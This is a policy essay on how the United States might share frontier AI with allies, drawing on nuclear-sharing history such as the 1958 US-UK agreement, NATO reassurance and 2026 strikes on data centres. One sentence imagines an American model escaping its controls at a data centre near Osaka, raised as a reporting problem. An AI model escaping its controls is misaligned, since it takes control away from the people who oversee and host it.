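Britain kept full control over the use of its weapons but not over their development. It tested its warheads underground in Nevada from 1962, and British testing there stopped when President George H. W. Bush halted American testing in 1992, a decision in which Britain had no say.

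The 1958 Agreement contains no promise to defend Britain; the US commitment to do so comes from the North Atlantic Treaty. According to the National Security Archive, American officials believed that Britain wanted its own nuclear force in case Washington did not come to its aid. The Agreement therefore helped Britain prepare for the possibility that the US guarantee would fail. This may have made Britain more secure, because the Soviet Union had to consider London's decisions as well as Washington's. But an ally that receives frontier AI technology on similar terms shouldn't take this as a promise of defence.

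### Quiet help for France

France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968, so it could fairly claim to have made substantial progress, but it got no comparable agreement. The United States had opposed an independent French force, and General de Gaulle had taken France out of NATO's military command in 1966.

The Nixon administration changed course in the early 1970s and secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons. American law still banned sharing weapon designs with them, so the Americans used what became known as negative guidance. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the right track. Richard Ullman, an American political scientist, revealed the arrangement in 1989.

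This kind of help suited both governments for a while. Washington could stop it at any time, and Paris could keep calling its force independent. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, also hoped to use the prospect of more help to influence French policy in Europe. But France had no written right to the help, and Congress could not examine what officials had given. Secret help also can't deter an enemy, because the enemy doesn't know about it.

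Negative guidance, or telling an ally what doesn't work, would be easier in AI than it was with warheads. A researcher who tells a friend at an allied laboratory that a promising training method fails at large scale might save the laboratory months and millions of dollars without sending a file. If a patron refuses all formal sharing, some sharing will probably happen this way, without security rules or any record.

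### The AI cooperation that exists

The closest AI equivalent of the joint working groups is the partnership between the two countries' testing institutes. In April 2024 the governments signed a memorandum under which the institutes would test models together, and later that year the institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one the AI Security Institute.

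The memorandum gives Britain far less than the 1958 Agreement does. British testers depend on companies for access, and the June 2026 order against foreign users apparently made no exception for them.

The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 is broader than the 1958 agreement but weaker. It is a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum technology and civil nuclear power, and under its terms it takes effect alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. American officials suspended it in December 2025, and press reports at the time blamed disputes over matters such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies. Cooperation on AI therefore depended on progress over tariffs and farm goods, whereas Britain had qualified for the 1958 agreement through its progress with nuclear weapons. Reviving the memorandum would leave AI cooperation dependent on trade talks unless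 the two governments rewrote that condition.

The 2021 AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States covers submarines and advanced technology, including AI. The three countries have used the technology part for military tasks such as processing submarine-hunting data, which involves much less than sharing a frontier model. The submarine part is a more useful guide. A British official told the Lords committee that Australia will receive complete, sealed power units for its nuclear-powered submarines and should never need access to the fuel inside. Australia gets the use of a reactor and training in how to look after it, but not designs like those Britain received in 1958.

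President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to build AI tools for science from the US Department of Energy's data and supercomputers. Some critics complain that it leaves allies out. This is true of most allies, but Britain has a partial way in because the department's Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories already exchange computing methods with Aldermaston. The 1958 Agreement might cover an AI system for warhead work, but it limits the shared information to defence, so it would be little help to a British university or AI company.

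### A design for AI

Applied strictly to frontier AI, the 1958 eligibility test would exclude every ally, because none has a project close enough to the frontier. It would also give allies a reason to build near-frontier projects in order to qualify for help, which a patron may least want to encourage. A better test would require a mutual defence treaty, the ability to protect what is shared, and skills that the patron lacks or needs more of. Britain's record in testing models would meet the last condition. Publishing the test would also let other allies see how to qualify.

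**What passes.** Each kind of help carries a different risk, so the agreement should treat them separately.

| What the patron could share | Closest nuclear parallel | Main risk | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Assessments of enemy capabilities | Exposing sources | Share routinely |
| Evaluation results | Joint working groups | Showing attackers what a model can do | Share routinely with the ally's testing institute |
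| Compute | The submarine reactor and its fuel | Diversion to other users | Reserve a share of capacity, with inspections |
| Training methods | Weapon designs | A rival with many chips could use them at once | Decide case by case, between named teams |
| Model weights | Finished warheads, which could not pass | A thief keeps a working copy for good | Access over the internet, or a sealed copy |

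Model weights are comparable to warheads because both are finished products. A country that received a bomb design in 1958 still needed reactors, enrichment plants and years of engineering to use it, whereas anyone who has the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Training methods are more like a bomb design. An ally with few chips would get little use from them, but China could use a leaked method immediately. The patron should therefore be more careful with methods than the ally's modest capabilities would suggest.

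A sealed copy would follow the Australian model. An allied data centre would hold the weights under confidential computing, so the ally could run the model but not read or copy it. The service would continue if a cable failed. But if only the patron held the keys, it could still cut the ally off for political reasons, so the two governments would have to agree on when it may withdraw them.

The ally should ask for a percentage of the patron's government-controlled compute capacity, or a place in the queue for new chips, rather than a fixed amount. If chip sales kept growing at their recent pace, a fixed allocation would shrink to about a hundredth of its original share of sales within five years.

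**Security.** The 1958 Agreement required both countries to keep their security standards at least as high as those in force when it began. That made sense for nuclear secrets, which both already guarded closely. AI data centres still lack an agreed high-security standard, so a minimum fixed today could be too low. The two sides should set a standard now, raise it as attackers improve, and let each other test their defences. Both should report accidents and intrusions within days, and neither should automatically lose access for reporting one honestly.

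The 1958 ban on passing secrets to third parties would work for AI methods and model weights, but it needs an exception for safety. If British testers found that a shared model could help someone attack hospitals, they should be able to warn other allies promptly without describing how the attack works. The ban should also cover contractors and foreign parent companies, because they may own much of the ally's computing capacity.

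**Duration and exit.** A ten-year framework with a yearly review of what it covers would suit AI better than a fixed list. Either side could leave on a year's notice. The patron could refuse to share a new model at any time, but it would have to give notice before withdrawing one that the ally's cyber defenders already relied on. Like the amended Agreement, the text should set out how, after the arrangement ends, each side will protect what it has learned. The patron can ask the ally to delete methods and data, but it can't verify that every copy is gone, so it should share only what it would accept the ally keeping.

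The 1958 Agreement exempted Britain from an existing legal ban on sharing, but American export rules no longer restrict the transfer of model weights, so an AI agreement would have little to exempt an ally from when signed. The most valuable clause for Britain might be a promise that any future ban, like the one in June 2026, will not apply to named British institutions without notice. This promise would constrain Washington very little until the next emergency, when a president would be most tempted to ignore it.

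### Objections

Private companies own most frontier AI technology. In 1958 the US government controlled nearly all the nuclear secrets, though even then it had to authorise a company to sell the submarine reactor. Washington could authorise Anthropic or OpenAI to share a model with Britain, but that wouldn't oblige them to do so. The companies would therefore have to sign any deal on weights and methods, probably in return for payment and protection from liability. Their consent matters much less for threat intelligence and evaluation results, which governments hold or can produce themselves, so an agreement could begin with those.

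AI models also become outdated much faster than warheads. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months, while the 1959 amendment alone had to wait sixty days before Congress. Under that procedure, an ally would always receive an outdated model. Governments could avoid most of the delay by approving categories of sharing in advance and letting officials decide on each model. Rapid progress also limits the damage from a leak, since stolen weights lose much of their value once better models are widely available. The skills of people who meet regularly stay useful for longer, which is a reason to put more effort into the working groups than into delivering any one model.

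The resentment of excluded allies is harder to fix. Dulles worried in 1957 that favouring Britain would complicate relations with other allies. Kennedy offered Polaris to France after Nassau, but France had neither the submarines nor a suitable warhead, and de Gaulle refused. In January 1963, weeks after the deal, he vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community. He had other reasons, but he saw the deal as evidence that Britain would always put Washington first, and Britain did not join until 1973. AUKUS caused a similar quarrel in 2021, when it led Australia to cancel a large submarine contract with France. In 2024 the British official who gave evidence to the Lords described relations with France as very good.

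Britain would bear some of this harm, particularly if a deal with Washington stopped it from sharing test results with European partners. The United States can reduce the resentment by giving all its treaty allies routine help, such as threat intelligence and warnings about dangerous models, and reserving for its privileged ally only the methods and sealed weights that become riskier with each new recipient. Germany or Japan might still object to second-class status, but their complaint would be weaker if the entry conditions were public and they had a realistic chance of meeting them, which de Gaulle did not have in 1962.

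## Keeping allies from concluding that they stand alone

Germany and Japan could probably accept seeing fewer of Washington's AI secrets than Britain does. They would worry much more if they thought Washington no longer treated an attack on them as its own problem. This is the fear of decoupling, which NATO spent about thirty years trying to calm, with mixed results.

### New York for Paris

By the end of the 1950s Soviet missiles could reach American cities, so a president who used nuclear weapons to defend Europe would risk his own country. When Charles de Gaulle met John F. Kennedy in Paris in 1961, he doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. Kennedy's assurances didn't persuade him, and France kept building its own nuclear force. That force did nothing for West Germany, which had promised not to make nuclear weapons.

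Washington's most ambitious answer was the multilateral force, a planned fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, each ship crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. The US Navy tested mixed crews on a destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, in 1964 and 1965. But Washington kept a veto on firing, so the allies would have paid for a share of the fleet without gaining a missile they could use on their own. The plan was meant mostly to build allies' confidence, and it failed to do so. France opposed it, Britain was lukewarm, Moscow objected to any German role, and President Johnson stopped pushing for it at the end of 1964.

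Joint control on land worked better. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a dual-key system. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could fire alone. In NATO's current version, the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, and Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian pilots train to drop them if an American president releases them. These arrangements give the hosts a military role and a veto over their own crews, but the hosts can't make a president release the weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser found no sign that stationing such weapons adds to deterrence, so the main gain was probably the hosts' confidence.

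Allied defence ministers use the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO set up in December 1966, to see American nuclear plans and argue about them. By 1969 they had agreed guidelines on how NATO might first use nuclear weapons. The group changed how allies are consulted but added no weapons, and the American president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It has lasted for sixty years, although France has never joined.

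The fear returned in 1977, when Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, complained that US–Soviet arms talks covered the missiles that threatened the superpowers but not those that threatened Europe. The SALT II treaty of June 1979 left out the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. That December NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks about removing them.

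American submarines could already hit most of the same targets, so the new missiles added less capability than one would expect from their number. Their location mattered more, because with American missiles in Europe aimed at the Soviet Union, a president would find it harder to keep a European war from reaching Soviet territory. NATO also created a Special Consultative Group, in which American officials briefed the allies on the talks. The missiles set off huge protests in the host countries, and in 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap them along with the SS-20s.

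### Computing at home, computing abroad

Healey's remark that allies need more convincing than enemies also applies to AI, which could separate allies from Washington in new ways. For example, the United States might protect its data centres at home while those abroad remain exposed. A rival could then destroy much of an ally's AI capacity in a war that barely affected American users.

Washington may now widen the gap on purpose. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, arguing that otherwise "China will take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He singled out Finland, where Google had announced three data centres in September as part of a $15 billion investment (Information Age, *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*).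 Finland is a treaty ally with one of the best cases for hosting, so the threat suggests that being a safe place for American computing isn't enough for an ally to get it.

The threat may never be carried out. Trump said he hadn't told his staff about it, and WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. A new tax would normally need approval from Congress, which Democrats will control from January. About three-quarters of American voters oppose a new data centre in their community, so companies have a strong reason to keep looking abroad.

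The allies noticed anyway. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and defence minister, replied that keeping all the infrastructure in the United States would itself be a vulnerability, and that this was partly why American companies wanted to build in Australia. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that Australia was going to be America's backup, "and nobody has said what Australia's is". He said that if one press conference could put the country's AI plans in doubt, Australia had "a lease" rather than sovereignty.

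Days before the threat, Trump had signed an AI cooperation initiative with Australia, India and Japan in Manila. At the press conference he said the United States would pursue it "on a limited basis", according to Head Topics' *Trump Vows Tremendous Tax on US Firms Building Data Centers Abroad*. He mentioned no exemption for allies.

### Help that stops in a crisis

A patron may also withhold models or chips when an ally needs them. The clearest case so far is the June 2026 US order cutting foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models. It came three days after Fable 5 went on sale and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), a report in the Estonian magazine Arvutimaailm.

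In a post quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order as protecting American forces and "international partners and allies", although allies were among those who lost access. She ended the post with "America First. Always".

The order didn't apply to Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so an ally that relied on those would hardly have noticed it. That is relevant to deciding what a guarantee should cover.

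Ukraine has had a worse experience. SpaceX has at times slowed the military satellite service that Ukraine uses, and disruptions in satellite support undermined its drone operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The case shows that a foreign supplier can reduce a service during a war without cutting it off, which a contract that only forbids cancellation wouldn't prevent. It doesn't prove that Washington would do the same to Japan, because Ukraine is a partner rather than a treaty ally and a company controlled the service.

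### Talks over the allies' heads

In October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey as part of ending the Cuban crisis. The administration kept the bargain secret from Turkey, which had agreed to host them. The Jupiters were nearly obsolete, and Turkey may have been no less safe without them, but the United States had traded away an ally's defences without asking it. Any US–China understanding on AI will make allies suspect that the same has happened to them.

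The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue aimed to protect both countries from AI risks, avoid misunderstandings, compare ways to test advanced models before release, and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Sputnik, the Russian state agency, carried his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

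Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was more cautious the same week, saying the talks were technical and there was nothing to announce. Just after a G7 meeting, he also told reporters, "We don't work for other countries", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

None of these officials mentioned data centres in other countries or American guarantees to allies, and neither did Beijing. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He also said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, and called this dialogue part of a relationship of "strategic stability".

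China's official press has been appealing directly to the allies. Science and Technology Daily told its English-language readers that middle powers were joining every AI initiative instead of choosing sides, and that a technologically strong country has a greater duty to provide "open, stable and predictable public goods". After the June order, that is a fairly apt criticism of Washington, but China also restricts its own technology exports, so it isn't an obvious alternative.

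Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their joint declaration, they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and called for UN reform and more fuel supplies (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). They also said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction (Cole, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, 2026). Neither account lists any commitment on AI, let alone allied computing.

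Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it. It is hard to infer a secret bargain from these two remarks.

Putin's reported remarks didn't touch on AI either. He recalled that the three countries were victors in the Second World War and said they held "joint responsibility for maintaining international peace". He also said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Xi told the other two that the world is at peace "when major powers live in harmony". That phrasing is uncomfortable for smaller countries, whose only part in the harmony is to accept it. Jonathan Eyal, of the London think tank RUSI, complained that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." European allies held their own meeting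 in Berlin that day.

There is no public evidence of a deal on allied computing, and some evidence against one. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to chips abroad, and the United States had just signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners. A government about to trade these measures away would more likely have delayed them.

An agreement that never mentions the allies could still hurt them. Suppose Washington and Beijing promised not to attack data centres on each other's territory. Both would be safer, but a Chinese commander who wanted to damage American AI could then attack only the sites in Japan, Australia and Finland. Schmidt was complaining about this same flaw in SALT II.

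The incident channel raises a smaller version of the problem. If an American model escaped its controls in a data centre near Osaka, officials in Washington could warn Beijing before Tokyo. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise keeping export controls and access to American models out of the talks. They want to keep the exchange modest and technical, but this would also reassure allies, who have reason to dislike AI being on the agenda of a trade negotiation.

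### What the allies think

Polls show that many people doubt American protection, although the main ones asked about war, not AI. In a 2025 survey by the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, 77% of respondents doubted that the United States would protect Japan in a military crisis. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a poll in January 2026 in which only 16% of people in the EU countries surveyed called the United States an ally.

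South Korea offers a rough test of whether consultation reassures allies. In 2023 Washington agreed to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group with Seoul, modelled loosely on NATO's, partly to calm demands for a South Korean bomb. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, then found that support for a South Korean bomb was 71% in 2024 and 76% in 2025, its highest figure since 2010. Trump's return to office may explain some of the rise, but the group still seems to have reassured officials more than voters, who never see its papers.

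European officials reacted to the June order by talking about independence. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said it underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty", though he said talks with allies would continue. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called access to AI capabilities essential to national security, according to the Romanian channel Antena 3 (*După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*).

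The evidence is thinner in the Gulf, because governments there seldom publish polls about defence. DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) quotes Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO, who says that the UAE has invested so much in AI "that turning around won't be an option". The UAE's public statements are a poor guide to what Abu Dhabi thinks, since the investigative group Bellingcat found signs that UAE authorities had repeatedly played down the damage from Iranian drones. The country's planned redesign of its AI campus is better evidence of its worries.

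### Europe's own computing, and France's bomb

CNAS (2025) reported growing interest among US allies in non-American computing. Europe has the most ambitious plans but has made little progress on them. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five AI Gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and in June 2025 it received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Texas had about as many chips running as are planned for each gigafactory.

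The delay matters more than the money. If the Commission approved a German site in mid-2027, its first chips would enter service at the end of 2030, based on the 42 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for Germany. France, which has set aside prepared sites, could be faster. Britain points to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to Arvutimaailm. If all of it went on finished data centres at $50 billion a gigawatt, it would pay for about 30 megawatts.

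A European cluster would only partly protect its users from an American cut-off. The chips would still come from Nvidia, under American export rules, and a model a generation or two behind might not be good enough for cyber defence. But the cluster would keep hospitals and ministries running, which the Commission could reasonably count as success.

France is also offering Europe some nuclear protection. In July 2025 France and Britain agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces, and declared that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would build more warheads and might temporarily send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries. Eight countries, including Germany, Poland and Britain, agreed to take part in exercises and discussions.

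The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. Macron can't run again in April 2027, and the far-right National Rally, which has led the polls, opposes sharing the deterrent. Germany would be swapping doubts about the next American president for doubts about the next French one, although two uncertain guarantors are harder for Moscow to dismiss than one. The offer also does very little to protect data centres, because a French threat to answer a strike on one with nuclear weapons is no easier to believe than an American threat.

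### Matching the remedy to the fear

NATO's record suggests that reassurance should start with what the ally fears. The proposed multilateral force offered allied governments a shared nuclear fleet, when they mainly wanted to know what Washington was planning.

| What the ally fears | Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike on its site that hardly hurts Washington | Reserve capacity in the United States | Capability | Washington could withhold the reserve |
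| Losing models or chips in a crisis | Guaranteed access to an older model, under shared keys | Capability | The newest models |
| A US–China deal that ignores it | A standing consultation group | Consultation | The president still decides |
| Military work on its soil that it doesn't know about | Joint control of the site | Capability and consultation | Slower decisions |

A consultation group should be small enough that officials can share secrets. Treaty allies that host large sites are the obvious members. American negotiators would brief them before and after each round of talks with China, as their predecessors did in the Special Consultative Group, and would warn a host about an incident on its territory no later than they warned Beijing. The group could also agree in advance that any promise not to attack data centres must cover allied sites. The Pax Silica working group on "SI security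 and resilience" could do some of this, but several of its members have no defence treaty with the United States, and officials are unlikely to discuss war plans in front of them.

Joint control needs two different mechanisms. For military work, the Thor missile system is a good model, since the host and the patron would both have to agree before armed forces used a commercial data centre. Either government could then refuse work that would make a building full of bank servers a lawful target.

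The same lock would not prevent a cut-off, because either side could stop the service. For ordinary use, engineers can divide a model's encryption key into three shares, any two of which unlock it. The patron, the host and another ally would hold one each. Washington couldn't switch the host off by itself, and the host couldn't run the model if the others objected. Anthropic or OpenAI would almost certainly refuse to put its best model under a system that let two foreign governments outvote the American one. They might accept it for a model a generation old, but the June order didn't affect such models anyway.

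Chips are harder to guarantee. A stockpile would lose its importance as quickly as a fixed allocation would, so a place in the queue for new chips is more useful to an ally.

Reserve capacity is expensive for one host, because an idle site earns nothing, and much cheaper for several. Suppose ten hosts each have a 100-megawatt site and a 5% chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that two or more lose theirs in the same year is about 9%:

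1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹

One reserve site would therefore be enough in about 91% of years, at a tenth of the cost to each host. The calculation assumes that the losses are unrelated, as they might be with fires and accidents. But Iran hit sites in two countries within about a day, so hosts in the same region shouldn't share a reserve. Until a host needs the chips, the reserve could run low-priority work that the operator can pause, such as research experiments.

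The Trump administration would find this remedy the easiest of the four to accept, because the building would be in America. For the same reason, an ally that mainly fears being cut off should want it least.

### Can a patron reassure too much?

One objection to strong guarantees is the risk of entrapment. The political scientist Michael Beckley examined 188 military disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010 and found at most five in which an alliance had helped draw it in. The small number may partly reflect how carefully Washington wrote its treaties, so it doesn't show that a looser promise would be safe.

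The criticism also applies poorly to some of the remedies above. A consultation group doesn't oblige anyone to fight. Reserve capacity should make war less likely, because a host that can move its work has less need for retaliation and an attacker gains less from the strike. The risk is greatest with public promises of a military response, like the one Harding proposed for critical American companies.

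There is better evidence that reassurance weakens an ally's own effort. Economists have argued since the 1960s that small members of an alliance tend to leave the spending to the largest one. In 2025, after Trump had questioned whether he would defend countries that paid too little, NATO's members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, a commitment that decades of polite requests hadn't produced.

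An ally that doubts its patron can spend money on things the patron doesn't want. France built nuclear weapons, and South Korea tried to. Similarly, an ally without secure access to American models has a reason to start its own frontier project. CNAS recommends spreading useful American AI applications abroad partly to reduce demand for independent computing. A host that accepts guaranteed access should understand that Washington also wants it to stay dependent, and it may want to keep a modest national cluster and people who know how to run it.

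A patron can avoid much of the free-riding by tying each form of help to something the host does. Hosts could earn a share of the reserve by buying spare transformers and guarding their substations. Hosts that admit inspectors could get older models under shared keys. A host that did neither would still have what its treaty promised.

As the attacks on the UAE and Bahrain showed, Gulf hosts risk being pulled into an American war, rather than the other way round. For them, the most valuable consultation would be a warning before American bombers take off, early enough to copy the data and evacuate the staff. Washington will be reluctant to promise that to any government that might leak it, and the UAE has no treaty it could use to insist on it.

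## Responding when an allied site is hit

If there is no warning, a host may first learn of an attack when its banking apps stop working. The operator, the host and the patron then have to find out what happened, keep services running, consult each other, choose a response and explain it. These tasks overlap, and the operator has to start moving customers' workloads long before anyone can prove who attacked.

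### Finding out what happened

Even after an open drone attack, it can be hard to tell whether the attacker meant to hit a data centre. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* finds it unclear whether Iran meant to hit Amazon's Bahrain facility in March, and RUSI attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. A president needs to know that a data centre was hit deliberately before retaliating on that basis.

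A group's claim of responsibility doesn't establish who carried out an attack, because the group may be shielding its sponsor. The Houthis in Yemen claimed the 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq. The United States blamed Iran the same day, but Britain, France and Germany took nine days to do so, and UN investigators later judged the Houthis unlikely to have launched it.

Cyberattacks usually take longer to trace. In October 2026 one disabled the refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, and France publicly blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards the next month, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). Iran rejected the accusation. In July, American intelligence agencies made a preliminary judgement that Iran was probably behind an attack on more than 30 town water systems in Minnesota.

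After an attack on a data centre, the operator has the access logs, the host's police have any drone wreckage, and the patron has satellite images and intercepted messages. They should agree beforehand how to preserve and share this evidence. Otherwise a hurried repair crew may throw some of it away.

### Keeping services running

Amazon's publications suggest that Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government data to the company's Bahrain region since 2019, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. A government that depends this heavily on one region needs a copy of its data in another country.

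It needs to make that copy in peacetime, because moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days. In Bahrain, customers had about a month between the first strike and the second, and they may not get that long again. Sean Gorman, the Air Force contractor, also told DefenseScoop that few fibre-optic routes link the region's data centres to their users, so damage to those routes could stop work from moving at all.

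How much data customers lose also depends on how often they copy it. A bank that makes copies every night could lose a day's payment records. Continuous copying might reduce that to a few seconds' worth, but the service would cost more.

National law can prevent companies from moving data abroad after an attack. The UAE generally has strict rules about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, but it let some organisations move theirs while Amazon made repairs, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Indian newspaper Mint. A host country could write that permission into law now, so that it applies automatically when an attack takes a site offline.

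Work that runs on AI chips is harder to move than a database because it needs spare chips at the destination. If a host loses 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity and its shared reserve holds 100, somebody has to decide which users lose service. Hospitals, payments and cyber defence would sensibly come before chatbots and research. The host should settle that order in advance, because every customer will call its own work essential after an attack.

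### Digital embassies

A state that runs its own servers can't ask a cloud company to move its services to another region. Estonia dealt with this by signing a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017 that gives a room in a Luxembourg data centre protections similar to an embassy's. The room holds copies of records such as the population, land and business registers. If Russia occupied Estonia or destroyed its servers, the government could still prove who its citizens were and who owned what.

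Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, described a smaller version to EnterpriseAM, in which servers inside an actual embassy run a state's work under that state's laws. The host country has to accept equipment it is not allowed to inspect, which Marks calls "a big ask". The state sending its data worries about being watched, because whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs there. Yasir Atalan of CSIS thinks governments will want reciprocity before they send such data abroad. Marks expects Gulf states to reach a simpler emergency arrangement first.

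A digital embassy's legal immunity doesn't protect it from drones, so its location matters most. A UAE digital embassy in Bahrain would have been within range of the same attacks, while one in Finland or India would not. An embassy basement could hold a country's registers but hardly the racks and cooling for a large AI service, so digital embassies protect a government's records well but do little to protect its AI industry.

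### Asking the host what it wants

The host may want less retaliation than the patron does, because the attacker is usually closer to the host. Two weeks after the attack on Abqaiq, Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS that he preferred a political solution to a military one. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, considered invoking NATO's Article 5 after Iran's cyberattack in 2022 and decided against it.

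The patron may need the host's airfields, and it needs the host's request if it wants to claim collective self-defence. The company should join the parts of the discussion that concern its staff and customers but shouldn't have a vote on military action. It may want to get back to business, or to leave.

### Three earlier attacks on partners

The 2019 attack on the Abqaiq oil facility in Saudi Arabia took about 5.7 million barrels a day off the market and killed nobody. Saudi Aramco restored most of the output within weeks. President Trump said the next day that the United States was "locked and loaded", then stressed that the attack was on Saudi Arabia, not America. Six days after the attack he announced sanctions on Iran's central bank, and the Pentagon said it would send troops and air defences. Reuters later reported that the United States had also carried out a secret cyber operation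 against Iran's ability to spread propaganda.

Saudi officials thanked Washington in public, but many people in the Gulf concluded that the United States would not fight for Saudi oil. Riyadh began talks with Tehran in 2021 and restored relations in 2023 in a deal that China brokered. Riyadh also had other reasons, including wanting to get out of the war in Yemen.

On 17 January 2022 the Houthis attacked a fuel depot and the airport in Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, killing three people. When they fired again a week later, American troops at Al Dhafra launched Patriot interceptors alongside the Emiratis. About two weeks after the first attack, the Pentagon said it would send a destroyer and F-22 fighters.

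The UAE received the most direct military help of the three partners but also complained the most. Its leaders thought Washington had responded slowly, and the American commander for the region did not visit until about three weeks after the attack. In March, the Emirati ambassador said the relationship was going through a "stress test". Axios reported that Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, apologised to the UAE's de facto ruler for the delay.

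On 15 July 2022 Iranian hackers took Albanian government websites and online services offline. Investigators found that the hackers had been inside the network for about 14 months. American experts arrived to help within weeks. On 7 September Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran, and the White House backed Albania the same day. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days later, eight weeks after the attack.

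Washington had already blacklisted that ministry in 2012, so the sanctions had little effect on it. Hackers struck the Albanian police's border system that weekend. Albania nevertheless seemed satisfied, and later invited an American team to search its networks. It had received practical help early, whereas the UAE had waited for a sign of concern.

### What Washington did about the data centres

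The American response to the 2026 data centre strikes is hard to separate from the war. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions in March. When Iran threatened 18 companies at the end of that month, an unnamed White House official said the US military "is and was prepared to curtail any attacks by Iran", according to NDTV's *'US Forces Ready'*. The official cited a 90% drop in Iranian missile and drone attacks as evidence.

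Interia's *Iran zagroził uderzeniem w gigantów USA. Biały Dom reaguje* reported that the US embassy in Saudi Arabia told Americans to take shelter and stay away from windows. An official's reply promised defence but did not mention punishment. Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again within about two days.

When Iran said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, Washington did not immediately comment, according to Altawell (2026) in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. The United States was bombing Iran that week, but it gave other reasons for the raids. NDTV Profit's *Iran Targets Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* reports that US Central Command described them as protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, while Trump linked them to the deaths of three American soldiers.

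Washington is not known to have publicly presented any sanction or strike as its response to an attack on a data centre. American forces bombed drone and missile launch sites, which helped protect data centres along with other potential targets. A Gulf host could fairly say that it received a lot of military help but was not told whether its data centres matter to Washington.

The United States may also have weakened its own case. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* briefly mentions, in an AI-generated summary, that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March. The evidence is thin, but if the report is true, Washington would find it awkward to argue that data centres are off limits, though it could still argue that a particular one was a lawful target.

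### Choosing a response

| Response | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Ready within days, with little risk of escalation | Iran and Russia are already under many of them |
| Cyber operation | Can disable the unit responsible without killing anyone | Needs access gained in advance, and the host may never see it |
| Military strike | Costs the attacker most and can destroy its launchers | The attacker may fire at the host again |
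| Stronger defences | Protect the host whoever attacked | Interceptors and skilled teams are scarce |
| Replacement computing | Restores services and reduces the gain from another attack | Needs spare chips, and costs the attacker nothing directly |

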